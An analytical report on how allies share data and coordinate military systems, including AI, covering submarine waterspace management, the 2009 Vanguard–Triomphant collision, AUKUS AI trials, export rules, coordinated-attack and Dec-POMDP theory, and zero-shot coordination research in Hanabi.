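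Some links use a data diode, which has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A secret network can take in an ally's tracks through a diode without any risk of its own data flowing out the same way. But the ally gets no acknowledgement through that link, so it cannot tell whether its tracks arrived. Deleting fields from a report also causes errors, because software further along may count the report twice if it lacks the original report's number.

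Coalitions can overcome much of this when they need to. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan included more than three dozen states, and at first most of their networks could not communicate with each other. According to Lin-Greenberg, the members had no common picture for surveillance or for coordinating artillery. NATO planners drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which carried far more than the vehicle positions in NATO's tracking service. The network became the basis for a permanent NATO arrangement. Smaller groups have gone further, as when Britain and the United States agreed in 1946 to give each other raw intercepted signals "continuously, currently, and without request".

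IFF keys have stricter controls than most information. A military IFF set needs an approved cryptographic device and the current secret key, which the crew or ground staff must load. Changing keys often limits the harm from a captured set, but each change can leave a friendly unit with the wrong key or none. Stricter control therefore makes it harder for an enemy to pose as a friend, but leaves more friendly units unable to identify themselves. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked even its Mode 1 codes.

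Export rules apply earlier, while companies are still designing the equipment. Under the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a company needs a licence or an exemption before it gives foreigners military equipment, technical data or advice. The rules can cover advice to an ally about the ally's own equipment. In its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the US State Department considered the case of an American company that advises Australia on certain classified electronics. If the advice itself is classified, the company cannot use the exemption for Australia and Britain, even if it uses no American hardware or data.

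### HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant

Submerged submarines can't see each other, and they rarely use active sonar because its pulses would give them away. Navies keep them apart through waterspace management. A headquarters on shore assigns each submarine a block of water for certain dates and separates it from other blocks by distance, depth or time. A submarine in transit gets a moving block, which advances along the planned route at the planned speed, and the captain has to stay inside it. Allies can exchange their blocks and check them for overlaps without telling the captains about each other, but some office must hold both sets of plans.

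Missile submarines are an exception, because waterspace agreements leave out their exact locations, according to The National Interest's *'Captain, We Hit a Submarine'*. These submarines are meant to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so their governments treat their positions as among their most valuable secrets.

In early February 2009, the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard, on patrol in the Atlantic, collided with the French Le Triomphant, which was on its way home to Brest. 19FortyFive's *When Two Nuclear Submarines Collided Underwater* describes damage to Vanguard's outer casing near the missile compartment and to the sonar dome in Le Triomphant's bow. Both boats were moving quietly and relying on passive sonar, which only listens, and neither detected the other in time. The head of the Royal Navy said the submarines had touched at low speed and nobody was hurt, according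 to a news report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *When SSBNs Collide* (2009).

On 6 February, France announced that Le Triomphant had struck an unknown underwater object. The two navies confirmed the collision ten days later. StrategyPage's *Why Boomers Collide* (2009) calls the first French statement a lie. But the French navy may not yet have known what its submarine had hit, since a crew that had heard nothing would have had little evidence to identify it.

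A rough calculation shows how unlucky the two navies were. Suppose that each always has one missile submarine at sea, and that both boats wander at random through the same million square kilometres. Their relative speed is 10 km/h, they collide if they pass within a strip 200 metres wide, and their depths overlap a tenth of the time. The average time between collisions is then

1,000,000 / (10 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 5,000,000 hours ≈ 570 years.

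Both navies had kept a boat on patrol almost continuously since the early 1970s. If the boats moved at random, the chance of at least one collision over 37 years would be about 6%. But both navies want deep, quiet water away from shipping, and both have ports on the eastern side of the Atlantic. If this confines both boats to the same 100,000 km², the average time between collisions falls to 57 years and the chance of at least one over 37 years rises to nearly 50%. At 10,000 km², they would collide about every six years.

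The figures are illustrative, and one accident is not enough to tell which area is right. Even so, they show why secrecy is a poor substitute for coordination when both sides look for the same thing. Two AI route planners searching the same ocean data for the quietest water might choose overlapping areas even more often than two naval staffs would.

Sharing a patrol area would also have carried a risk. If Britain had told France only which half of the ocean its submarine would use that month, anyone who obtained the message could have halved the area to search. Both governments may have considered one non-fatal collision in nearly four decades preferable to that risk. 19FortyFive reports that they tightened coordination afterwards, so they evidently thought some improvement was possible.

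### Territorial Dispute

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when several states secretly break into the same computer. One clumsy intruder can alert the owner to all of them, and one intruder can copy another's tools. An agency can't realistically prevent either by circulating a list of its targets.

A US National Security Agency (NSA) team named Territorial Dispute wrote scripts to recognise other states' hackers without those states' cooperation. The security company Virsec dates the team to 2007. *Leaked NSA dump contains tools developed by NSA Territorial Dispute* (Paganini, 2018) reports that CrySyS Lab, a security research group in Budapest, and the company Ukatemi found the scripts in a collection of NSA hacking tools published in 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers.

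According to CrySyS Lab's analysis, the scripts covered about 45 hacking groups or tools. Once an NSA operator had access to a computer, a script searched it for a few traces of each, such as a particular file name or an entry in the system's settings. If it found a match, the operator saw a short instruction, for example to pull back or ask for help. Some of the warnings concerned friendly tools.

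This method could tell friend from foe without a reply from the other state, which might never learn that the Americans had been there. But it could find only tools the NSA had already studied, and it could miss a new version of an ally's tool that left different traces. Someone other than the ally could also be using a tool the NSA recognized. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) point out in *Walking in your enemy's shadow* that state hackers break into each other's operations and reuse each other's tools.

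After the NSA's secret list leaked, every group on it could learn which traces the NSA used to identify it and change them. The scripts contain the NSA's instructions to its operators, so they don't show how often an operator encountered an ally or withdrew in time.

An AI agent could run the same check without a human operator and withdraw faster. But agents that write new code for each job may leave few consistent traces, and others could then recognise them only if their owners deliberately added a signal.

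### Why learned models are harder to share

A learned model consists of weights, millions or billions of numbers set during training, so its owner has no list of rules to give an ally. If ally B wants to know whether ally A's model will mistake B's new drone for an enemy, the surest way to find out is to test the model on the drone.

A has good reasons to refuse. Anyone with a copy of the model can privately test thousands of disguises on it until one works, so a stolen copy would help an enemy as much as it helped B. The training data are also sensitive because, as Lin-Greenberg explains, raw images and intercepted signals contain technical details that reveal what a state's sensors can and cannot detect. B most needs a list of the model's known errors, but that list would also show an enemy how to get past A's defences.

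Without a copy of A's model, B has to rely on live exercises, which produce evidence slowly. If B's drones meet A's system n times without a mistake, B can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without an error. An exercise with 50 encounters a day would need two months. With a copy, B could run 3,000 simulated encounters overnight, although the result would be only as reliable as the simulation. When A retrains its model, B must start again or find a reason to think the change is harmless.

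Lin-Greenberg argues more broadly that AI will make alliances harder to run. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as briefings that leave out sources and methods. Building AI together requires sharing much more data, and in raw form, which even close allies hesitate to do. An enemy can also corrupt the data of the least protected member, and the errors then spread to everyone who trains on it. Faster weapons leave governments less time to agree, and members will differ in how much they trust AI.

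The argument about data is the strongest part, because it follows from existing release rules and from what raw data contain. But it applies mainly to allies who want to build a system together. To hold fire on B's drone, A needs to know that the drone is B's, but it does not need B's training data. B needs some assurance about how A's system will react. Allies who only operate side by side can share much less than Lin-Greenberg's account of joint development might suggest.

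His warning about corrupted data is plausible, but it rests on a laboratory experiment in which researchers made a road-sign classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. He gives no example from an alliance. His evidence on trust is even weaker. In the 2018 survey he cites, 25% of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 13% of Japanese, 21% of Canadians and 43% of Turks. The survey covered the general public's views of AI as a whole, before current systems existed. Commanders who have trained with a particular system may think differently.

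Lin-Greenberg compares the problem of decision time to one NATO faced in the late 1970s, when its analysts cut their estimate of the warning before a Soviet attack from 30 days to 14. That left allied governments four days to decide instead of a week, and NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to act on their own. Lin-Greenberg suggests doing the same for AI, but admits that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments did not want. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had that kind of authority and used it because the aircraft was mislabeled.

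### AUKUS: three countries run each other's models

AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, is the best test of whether allies will share military AI. Its first part concerns nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and its second, Pillar II, covers advanced technology, including AI.

The first AUKUS AI trial took place on Salisbury Plain in England in April 2023, with more than 70 people. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), teams from the three countries jointly trained models to recognise military vehicles and flew the models on British and Australian drones. The vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior, a hired self-propelled gun and a former Eastern Bloc armoured vehicle. During the trial, the teams added new targets, retrained models while the drones were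 in the air and passed the new versions to each other. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reports that the countries also ran models on one another's drones.

The three governments called this a success, and it did show that the exchange was technically possible. The British release gives no detection rates or counts of false alarms, so it does not show how well the models worked. Most of the named vehicles were types that Britain used or had used. A model that recognises a Warrior cannot necessarily tell whose it is, and the release does not describe a test of that ability.

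Later that year the allies looked for weaknesses in each other's machines. In a trial in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023, the Australians used jamming and lasers against two British robotic vehicles and three American ones, as Janes reports, and disrupted their navigation and timing. According to the UK government, the vehicles carried out missions such as route reconnaissance under these attacks. The trial disclosed a lot, because a partner that watches a vehicle fail under jamming learns how to stop it. In December the British defence laboratory Dstl (2023) announced that British algorithms had processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time.

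In 2024 several drones from each country flew in the same airspace during an American exercise, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes one sequence in which a British drone located opposing forces and a second drone sent detailed images to confirm the find. An "AI officer" at a command post checked the result and authorised an Australian drone to make a simulated strike.

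Kimberly Sablon, the American official in charge of the programme, said the partners could now combine any of their datasets, models and platforms. She also said, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), that the coalition's AI no longer depended solely on American operational data. This counts against the strongest reading of Lin-Greenberg's prediction, since three states did share data and models for finding targets. But they have exchanged intelligence for generations, so they are the allies most likely to succeed. Their experience is weak evidence of what NATO's 32 members or a coalition formed in a few weeks could do.

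Freely combining datasets, models and aircraft also multiplies the testing. Three datasets, three types of model and three aircraft make 27 combinations. Checking that a combination's error rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters without a mistake, or 81,000 for all 27. Retraining a model in flight also creates a new version that nobody has tested with the others. Using one model everywhere would avoid many mismatches, but all three countries would then share its errors.

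The trials have since grown. In October 2024, according to an Australian Department of Defence summary, operators in Australia and the United States took control of each other's uncrewed vessels from across the Pacific. In July 2025 an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to search for submarines in data from all three countries' sonar buoys. The aircraft's operators were "always in control", according to the department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

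The most recent land trial was on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. Soldiers launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics*, 2026). The drones divided an area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. Engineers retrained the models in the field and exchanged them using common standards. A shared command hub passed mission and sensor data between the three forces almost immediately.

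Routine use is further off. In June 2026 a British minister said the AUKUS AI Toolbox, which will let the partners train and share models quickly, existed only in early versions (UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS*, 2026). Eight days later he said the submarine-hunting algorithms were still only planned for British P-8s, although Britain was receiving data and lessons from its partners' flights (UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8*, 2026).

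In all these trials the allies avoided the problems of separately built systems by building, training or controlling the systems together. The trials show what willing partners can do with months of preparation and engineers from each side in the field. None of the AUKUS releases describes the harder case, an encounter between two systems whose owners have shared nothing in advance.

### Release rules for AI in NATO and AUKUS

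NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 with six principles, including reliability and traceability. But NATO cannot enforce AI standards on its members, according to *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. The analysis also lists data sharing between partners' systems as an unsolved problem and recommends that members coordinate before their national designs diverge. In practice, each member decides which of its models and data the others may see.

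AUKUS went further and changed the law. Since 1 September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange most military goods and technical data without an American licence. By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined, according to the US State Department. Officials checked three months of licence requests for the two countries and found that about 18% fell outside the exemption because they involved items on an Excluded Technology List. Those requests took 16.6 days on average, which is too long for a crew that needs an answer during an operation, even though it is quick for procurement.

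The list as published in the Federal Register (2024) has no entry for AI as such, although Salem (2026), in *State Dept*, writes that it includes AI capabilities. A model could still fall under the list if it counted as technical data for excluded equipment, such as certain classified sensors. The list also excludes classified cryptographic devices, the kind of equipment that secure friend-or-foe identification depends on. Britain and Australia have their own lists, and the State Department expects that the three will never match exactly.

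Officials from all three governments want to loosen these rules. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called the list an "800-pound gorilla" in Senate testimony in March 2026. A month earlier, Australian and American officials had agreed in an exchange of letters that companies should use exemptions instead of applying for licences wherever they can. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), a joint fact sheet from August, notes that the letters left the law unchanged.

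On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers promised to narrow the list, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. They also announced a project to develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for underwater drones, with deliveries from 2027. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warns in *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) that the list may cover the project's technology. The list's exclusions include know-how about classified drone payloads and about classified ways of making underwater drones harder to detect. The project's drones will share waters with allied submarines, and the quieter the drones are, the more their safety will depend on allies knowing where they are.

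## What theory proves about agents built apart, 1978–2020

Allies whose quiet drones share the same waters can keep them apart by exchanging messages, by following rules agreed in advance, or by each correctly guessing what the other will do. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have proved what agents can and cannot achieve in these ways. An agent in these proofs is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, so the results apply to AI systems as directly as to human crews. But they apply only where the proofs' assumptions hold, and allied systems meet only some of them.

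### The coordinated attack problem

*Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) traces the problem to a 1975 paper on computer networks and to the database researcher Jim Gray, who described it in 1978. Gray wanted two databases to either both record a transaction or both drop it. The problem is usually described with two generals instead of databases.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hills overlooking a valley that the enemy holds. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no initial plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour but may get lost or be captured.

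General A sends "Attack at dawn". He can't tell whether the message arrived, so he waits for an acknowledgement. General B sends one, but he knows that A won't attack without it, so B needs confirmation that it arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one can't tell whether it arrived.

A short proof shows that no exchange of messages can end this doubt. Suppose that some procedures guarantee a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the enemy captures the messenger. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the generals could drop it. By the same reasoning, they could drop the next message, and so on until none are left. General B would then have to attack without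 ever having heard of the plan, which is impossible. So no such procedure exists, and the generals never attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through.

The proof assumes that the generals start without a plan. If they had agreed a week earlier to attack at dawn on Friday, they would need no messenger. The proof also assumes that A attacking without B and B attacking without A are both unacceptable. Allied air defence often needs to prevent only one such mismatch. For example, if ally B wants to fly a drone through ally A's sector, it sends A a request with a place and a time. A holds fire there as soon as it receives the request, and B flies only if it receives A's acknowledgement.

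| What arrives | What A does | What B does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fires as usual | Keeps the drone away | No loss, no flight |
| The request only | Holds fire | Keeps the drone away | No loss, but a needless gap in A's defences |
| The request and the acknowledgement | Holds fire | Flies the drone | Safe flight |

Two messages are enough to protect the drone, and they disclose one place and one time. The drawback is in the middle row, where an enemy could get through the gap. If A's commander considered that gap as unacceptable as shooting down the drone, the allies would face the same problem as the generals, and no number of messages could rule out both mistakes.

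Coordination is also easier when messages are reliable in one direction. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* lists variants in which the enemy can capture only one general's messengers. The other general can then wait to hear whether his partner is ready, decide for both of them, and send a decision that is sure to arrive. A powerful ground transmitter and a small drone with a weak radio might come close to this arrangement, if nobody jams the transmitter.

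### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explained the generals' difficulty by distinguishing several states of group knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could work it out by pooling what they know. When A's battery shot down B's drone in the border example, the two allies had distributed knowledge that the drone was friendly, since A's radar had the drone's position and B's network had its identity.

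Write *E*φ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Then *E*²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on for higher powers. A fact is common knowledge, written *C*φ, if every level holds:

*C*φ = *E*φ and *E*²φ and *E*³φ and so on without end.

An old puzzle about muddy children shows that the levels can matter in practice. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. But before he spoke, Alice did not know that Bob knew, because she might have been clean, and then Bob would have seen no mud. The father then asks whether either of them can prove that they are muddy, and both answer no. Bob would have answered yes if he had seen no mud on Alice, so she can work out that she is muddy, and Bob can work out the same about himself. When the father asks again, both say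 yes.

Halpern and Moses proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, the attack must be common knowledge. That requires infinitely many levels of knowledge, whereas two are enough for two muddy children, and each delivered message adds at most one level. More generally, if messages can fail, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. A shared clock can create common knowledge without messages, because at five o'clock everyone who can see it knows that it is five and knows that the others know.

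A common state, in which all the systems hold the same facts when they act, requires much less. A and B may both have the drone's correct route even though B doesn't know that A has received it. That is enough to save the drone if B flies anyway, but B can't know beforehand that the flight is safe.

Timing can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose A sends B a message without a timestamp, and it arrives either instantly or after half a second. A must wait half a second to be sure that B has it. B can't tell when A's wait began, so each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another half-second. Ten levels take five seconds, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so A and B never reach it. If their clocks agreed perfectly and A timestamped the message, they would have common knowledge half a second after A sent it. But no two real clocks agree perfectly,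 so strictly speaking, even two people who shake hands on a deal never have common knowledge of it.

People and computers still coordinate all the time because, Halpern and Moses argued, most tasks don't need perfect simultaneity. If agents only have to act within a short interval of each other, a weaker kind of common knowledge is enough, and a reliable broadcast with a bounded delay can provide it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) instead redefines common knowledge in terms of what A knows when she sends a message and what B knows when he receives it, even if hours pass in between. Under this definition, a note sent by carrier pigeon becomes common knowledge as long as the pigeon is certain to arrive.

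The new definition seems right for ordinary delays, since people on a video call don't act as if a lag of a few milliseconds left the others in doubt. It does not help when messages may be lost. Halpern and Moses proved that over links that can fail, no procedure can guarantee even that one general will eventually follow the other into battle. Jamming or terrain can make military radio links fail in this way.

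### Acting together with high probability

If messages get lost at random, sending several copies can make it nearly certain that one arrives. General A can decide to attack and send several messengers with the same order. If each has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance that B hears nothing is one in 1,000 with three messengers and one in a million with six. But the losses may not be independent. A jammer or a mountain can block every copy at once, and then extra messengers don't help.

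George Varghese and Nancy Lynch worked out what two generals can achieve when an enemy chooses which of their messages to destroy. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) describe Varghese and Lynch's method in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*. Both generals favour an attack, and they exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. At the start, one of them draws a secret random number between 1 and *R* and includes it in his messages. Each general also keeps a count that starts at 0. When he hears the other's count, he sets his own to one more than the lower of the two. After the last round, a general attacks if he knows the secret number and his count has reached it.

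The two counts never differ by more than one. Suppose that *R* is 10 and the enemy lets every message through for four rounds, destroys one of the two messages in the fifth, and destroys every message after that. One general ends with a count of 5 and the other with 4.

| Secret number | General with count 5 | General with count 4 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Attacks | Attacks | 40% |
| 5 | Attacks | Stays | 10% |
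| 6 to 10 | Stays | Stays | 50% |

Wherever the enemy cuts the link, at most one value of the secret number makes the generals act differently, so the chance of a mismatch is at most 1/*R*. Varghese and Lynch had shown that no method could do better than 1/(*R* + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum then proved that 1/*R* is the best possible. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, describes the relaxed problem as a version of standard coordinated attack with less coordination.

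Reducing the risk of mismatch to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 1,000. If a round lasts a tenth of a second, 100 rounds take ten seconds, which is acceptable for planning a patrol but probably too long for an air-defense battery whose screen shows a missile. The method also fails if the enemy can read the secret number, so it needs encryption. If the generals can count on at least one message getting through in every round, the lower bound that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove for the risk shrinks much faster, by a factor of three per round, but they do not show that any method achieves it.

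### Planning for two agents that see different things

The generals make a single decision, whereas allied systems usually make many in a row, each on partial information. The standard model of this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines it for two agents by the following parts, illustrated here with two allied air-defence systems.

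| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Where every aircraft is, and whose it is |
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | The actions open to each agent | Fire, hold, query |
| *P*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) | The probability that the two actions turn state *s* into *s*′ | How likely a missile is to hit |
| *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) | The reward, which both agents share | A large penalty for a lost friend |
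| Ω₁, Ω₂ | What each agent can observe | Radar tracks, IFF answers |
| *O*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′, *o*₁, *o*₂) | The probability that the agents observe *o*₁ and *o*₂ | How often each radar mislabels a friend |
| *T* | The number of steps | The length of the raid |

A policy specifies what an agent does after every sequence of observations it might have made. The task is to choose one policy for each agent to maximize the expected total reward over *T* steps. An agent can use only its own observations, so neither policy can depend directly on what the other agent has seen.

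The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and makes one of two observations after each step. Over three steps, an agent faces seven possible histories (one before any observation, two after the first and four after the second), so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and the pair has 16,384 combinations. Over five steps, the pair has about 4.6 billion billion combinations, and over ten steps, the number has 616 digits.

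Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for even two agents is NEXP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This holds even if *T* is smaller than the number of states. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The large number of options would not prove this by itself, because a clever method may avoid checking most of them. Planning for a single agent with partial information is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe to be easier, and planning for a single agent that sees everything can be done in polynomial time.

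The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the planning problem, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The tiles must match if the squares are neighbours and be identical if the squares are the same. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have worked out a complete, correct tiling beforehand and both answer from it. The problem is hard because each agent's behaviour must fit everything the other might have seen.

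The result still holds if the agents' combined observations always reveal the whole state. Two allies could therefore know the whole state between them and still face the harder problem if they didn't share what they observed.

Communication can remove this difficulty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) adds messages to the model and proves that planning becomes PSPACE-complete if sending them carries no penalty and they always arrive instantly and correctly. Each agent reports everything it observes, so all the agents have the same information and the team can plan as if it were one agent. The paper also proves that no other communication policy does better under these conditions.

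This is the strongest theoretical argument for a shared picture, but its conditions leave out most of what makes alliances difficult. An agent that sends a message in this model knows that the others have received it, which the generals could never know. Disclosure also carries no risk by default. The model allows a penalty for each message, which could represent the danger of a leak, but with arbitrary penalties the problem is NEXP-complete again.

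Separating the agents is another way to make the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004), the problem becomes NP-complete if neither agent's actions affect what the other sees or where it can go, and together they see everything. That is still hard in the worst case, but believed to be far easier than NEXP-complete problems. Assigning each ally its own block of sea or air, as headquarters did to keep submarines apart long before anyone had classified the problem, comes close to this condition and requires no live exchange of observations.

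These are worst-case results about optimal plans. Real problems often have a structure that makes them easier, and a good but suboptimal plan may be enough. The results also assume that one planner knows the whole model and writes both policies, whereas allies with separate programmes have no such planner.

### Teammates who have never met

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that could work with unfamiliar teammates. They compare such an agent to a footballer who joins a pick-up game abroad without speaking the language. The teammates come from different programmers and may lack a common protocol or world model. In the proposed test, evaluators take a team that can do the job, replace one randomly chosen member with the new agent, and score the result. They repeat this with many teams and tasks and add up the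 scores. The total measures only the new agent, and its designer can't raise it by changing the teammates.

In one example, two agents take turns choosing among slot machines. The first knows what each machine pays on average. The second can use only the two worse machines and always picks whichever has paid best so far. The first agent may do better by sometimes playing one of the worse machines, so that the second learns which of them to prefer. A new allied system might similarly help an older one that nobody can reprogram by acting in ways the older one can interpret.

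This approach requires watching the teammate for a while, but two air-defence systems may meet for only a few seconds, and a shootdown is not an acceptable way to learn. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied agents that must cooperate the first time they meet, without practising together. They asked what training method the agents' independent designers should agree on, and gave cars from different manufacturers as an example.

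The usual method at the time was self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and a second group trained elsewhere can settle on a different one. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9.

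Self-play agents choose one of the nine better levers and score 1 in training. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so two agents trained apart match only one time in nine. Their average score is

1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

If both players pull the lever that pays 0.9, they match every time and score 0.9. That lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.12, because both players can single it out.

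Other-Play is a way of training agents to find such choices. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest *J*. Other-Play instead maximises the average of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, this means shuffling the nine equal levers before the partner chooses. A policy that relies on "the third lever from the left" then scores 0.11 in training too, so the agent learns to avoid it. No shuffle can move the only lever that pays 0.9.

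Other-Play works only if both builders use it. If A trains its agent with Other-Play and B uses self-play, A's agent pulls the tenth lever, B's pulls one of the other nine, and they score 0 every time, which is worse on average than if both had used self-play. The agents also have to see the same game. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging which lever is the odd one out, both get it right 81% of the time, and the average score falls from 0.9 to about 0.73.

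### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about colour or number, discards a card or plays one. Together, the players try to build five stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Self-play agents learn private codes, as *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains. A hint of "blue", for example, may mean "play your leftmost card".

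The researchers used each of four methods to train 12 agents with different random starting points or neural network layouts. They then paired the agents with each other, a test known as cross-play. The base method, SAD, was the best self-play method of the time. Some versions were also trained to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with its own training partner | Score with a separately trained agent |
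|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a builder who tested agents only with the partners they trained with could not have told these methods apart. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second". Other-Play helped a great deal, but so did the extra task, which made agents rely more on what they knew about the cards.

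Even the right-hand column is a lenient test, because the paired agents came from the same laboratory and were trained by the same method. Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the bots. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it scored 9.15 with people. The best Other-Play bot scored 15.75 with them. The players were not experts, so their mistakes probably account for some of the lost points. Still, the self-play bot's high score with near-identical agents was a poor guide to how it would do with outsiders.

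*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) narrowed the gap further by training agents to interpret a partner's moves without assuming any private code. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 with separately trained ones. The gap for Off-Belief Learning agents was much smaller. Researchers were still asking in 2026 whether such tests are demanding enough. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well these methods perform when implementation details differ, as they certainly would between two defence companies.

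The agents of 2020 were small networks that could play only one game and could not discuss it. Current language models can read the rules and negotiate, and experimenters have since paired models from different builders. The Hanabi scores are therefore weak evidence of how well today's AI coordinates. But the agents failed because training does not favour one equally good convention over another, and that does not depend on the size of the network.

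### Where the theory fits allies

| Assumption | Results that use it | Does it hold for allied systems? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents share a goal | All of them | Mostly, during operations |
| Messages can fail | Coordinated attack | Yes |
| Every agent knows the rules | Dec-POMDP planning, Other-Play | Often not |
| Every agent has the same model of the environment | Dec-POMDP planning, Other-Play | No |
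| The builders use the same training method | Other-Play | Only if they agree to |
| The partner's behaviour stays the same | Learning about a teammate | Not after a software update |

In 1994, for example, the F-15 pilots did not know that the Black Hawks were exempt from the entry rule. In the lever game, this would be like one player not knowing that the tenth lever exists.

For allies, impossibility proofs are more dependable than demonstrations of what works, because the proofs still hold when allies know less about each other's systems than the theory assumes. If generals who know each other's procedures perfectly can't guarantee a joint attack, generals who know less can't either. But Other-Play's good scores depend on both agents having the same description of the game, and may disappear if the descriptions differ.

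In a Dec-POMDP, the table *O* would be the hardest information to obtain, and a joint planner would need it from both allies. It contains each side's sensor errors, which they have good reason to hide. Allies can often share the rules and the meaning of signals, because an enemy gains little from knowing that a certain turn means "friend" if it can't make the turn at the right time and place.

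## Ways to share only what safety needs

Allies can share everything on one platform, or have their computers check whether two plans clash without either ally seeing the other's plan. Several arrangements lie between these extremes. Drone companies and satellite operators have tried some of them, because they also want to avoid collisions without giving away their plans. Under any arrangement, a partner may be silent, late or wrong, and an enemy may impersonate it.

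### One platform for everyone

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American software company Palantir (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. American commands already used Maven heavily to share and analyse planning data, according to *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (Breaking Defense, 2025). In August NATO's training centre in Norway began teaching staff to use it in exercises (Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025).

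A common platform replaces the links between national databases with one database. When an ally corrects a position, everyone with access sees the correction, and nobody has to translate it into another format. The same report is also less likely to arrive twice by different routes and look like two observations. The platform can still apply release rules by hiding some entries from some users, but each ally has to enter its data first.

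The main objection is dependence on the supplier. Breaking Defense notes that NATO committed itself to American software during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. If the supplier or its government withdrew support, every headquarters that relied on the platform would be affected at the same time. Members could keep national systems as a backup, but they would then have to pay for both and keep staff trained on both.

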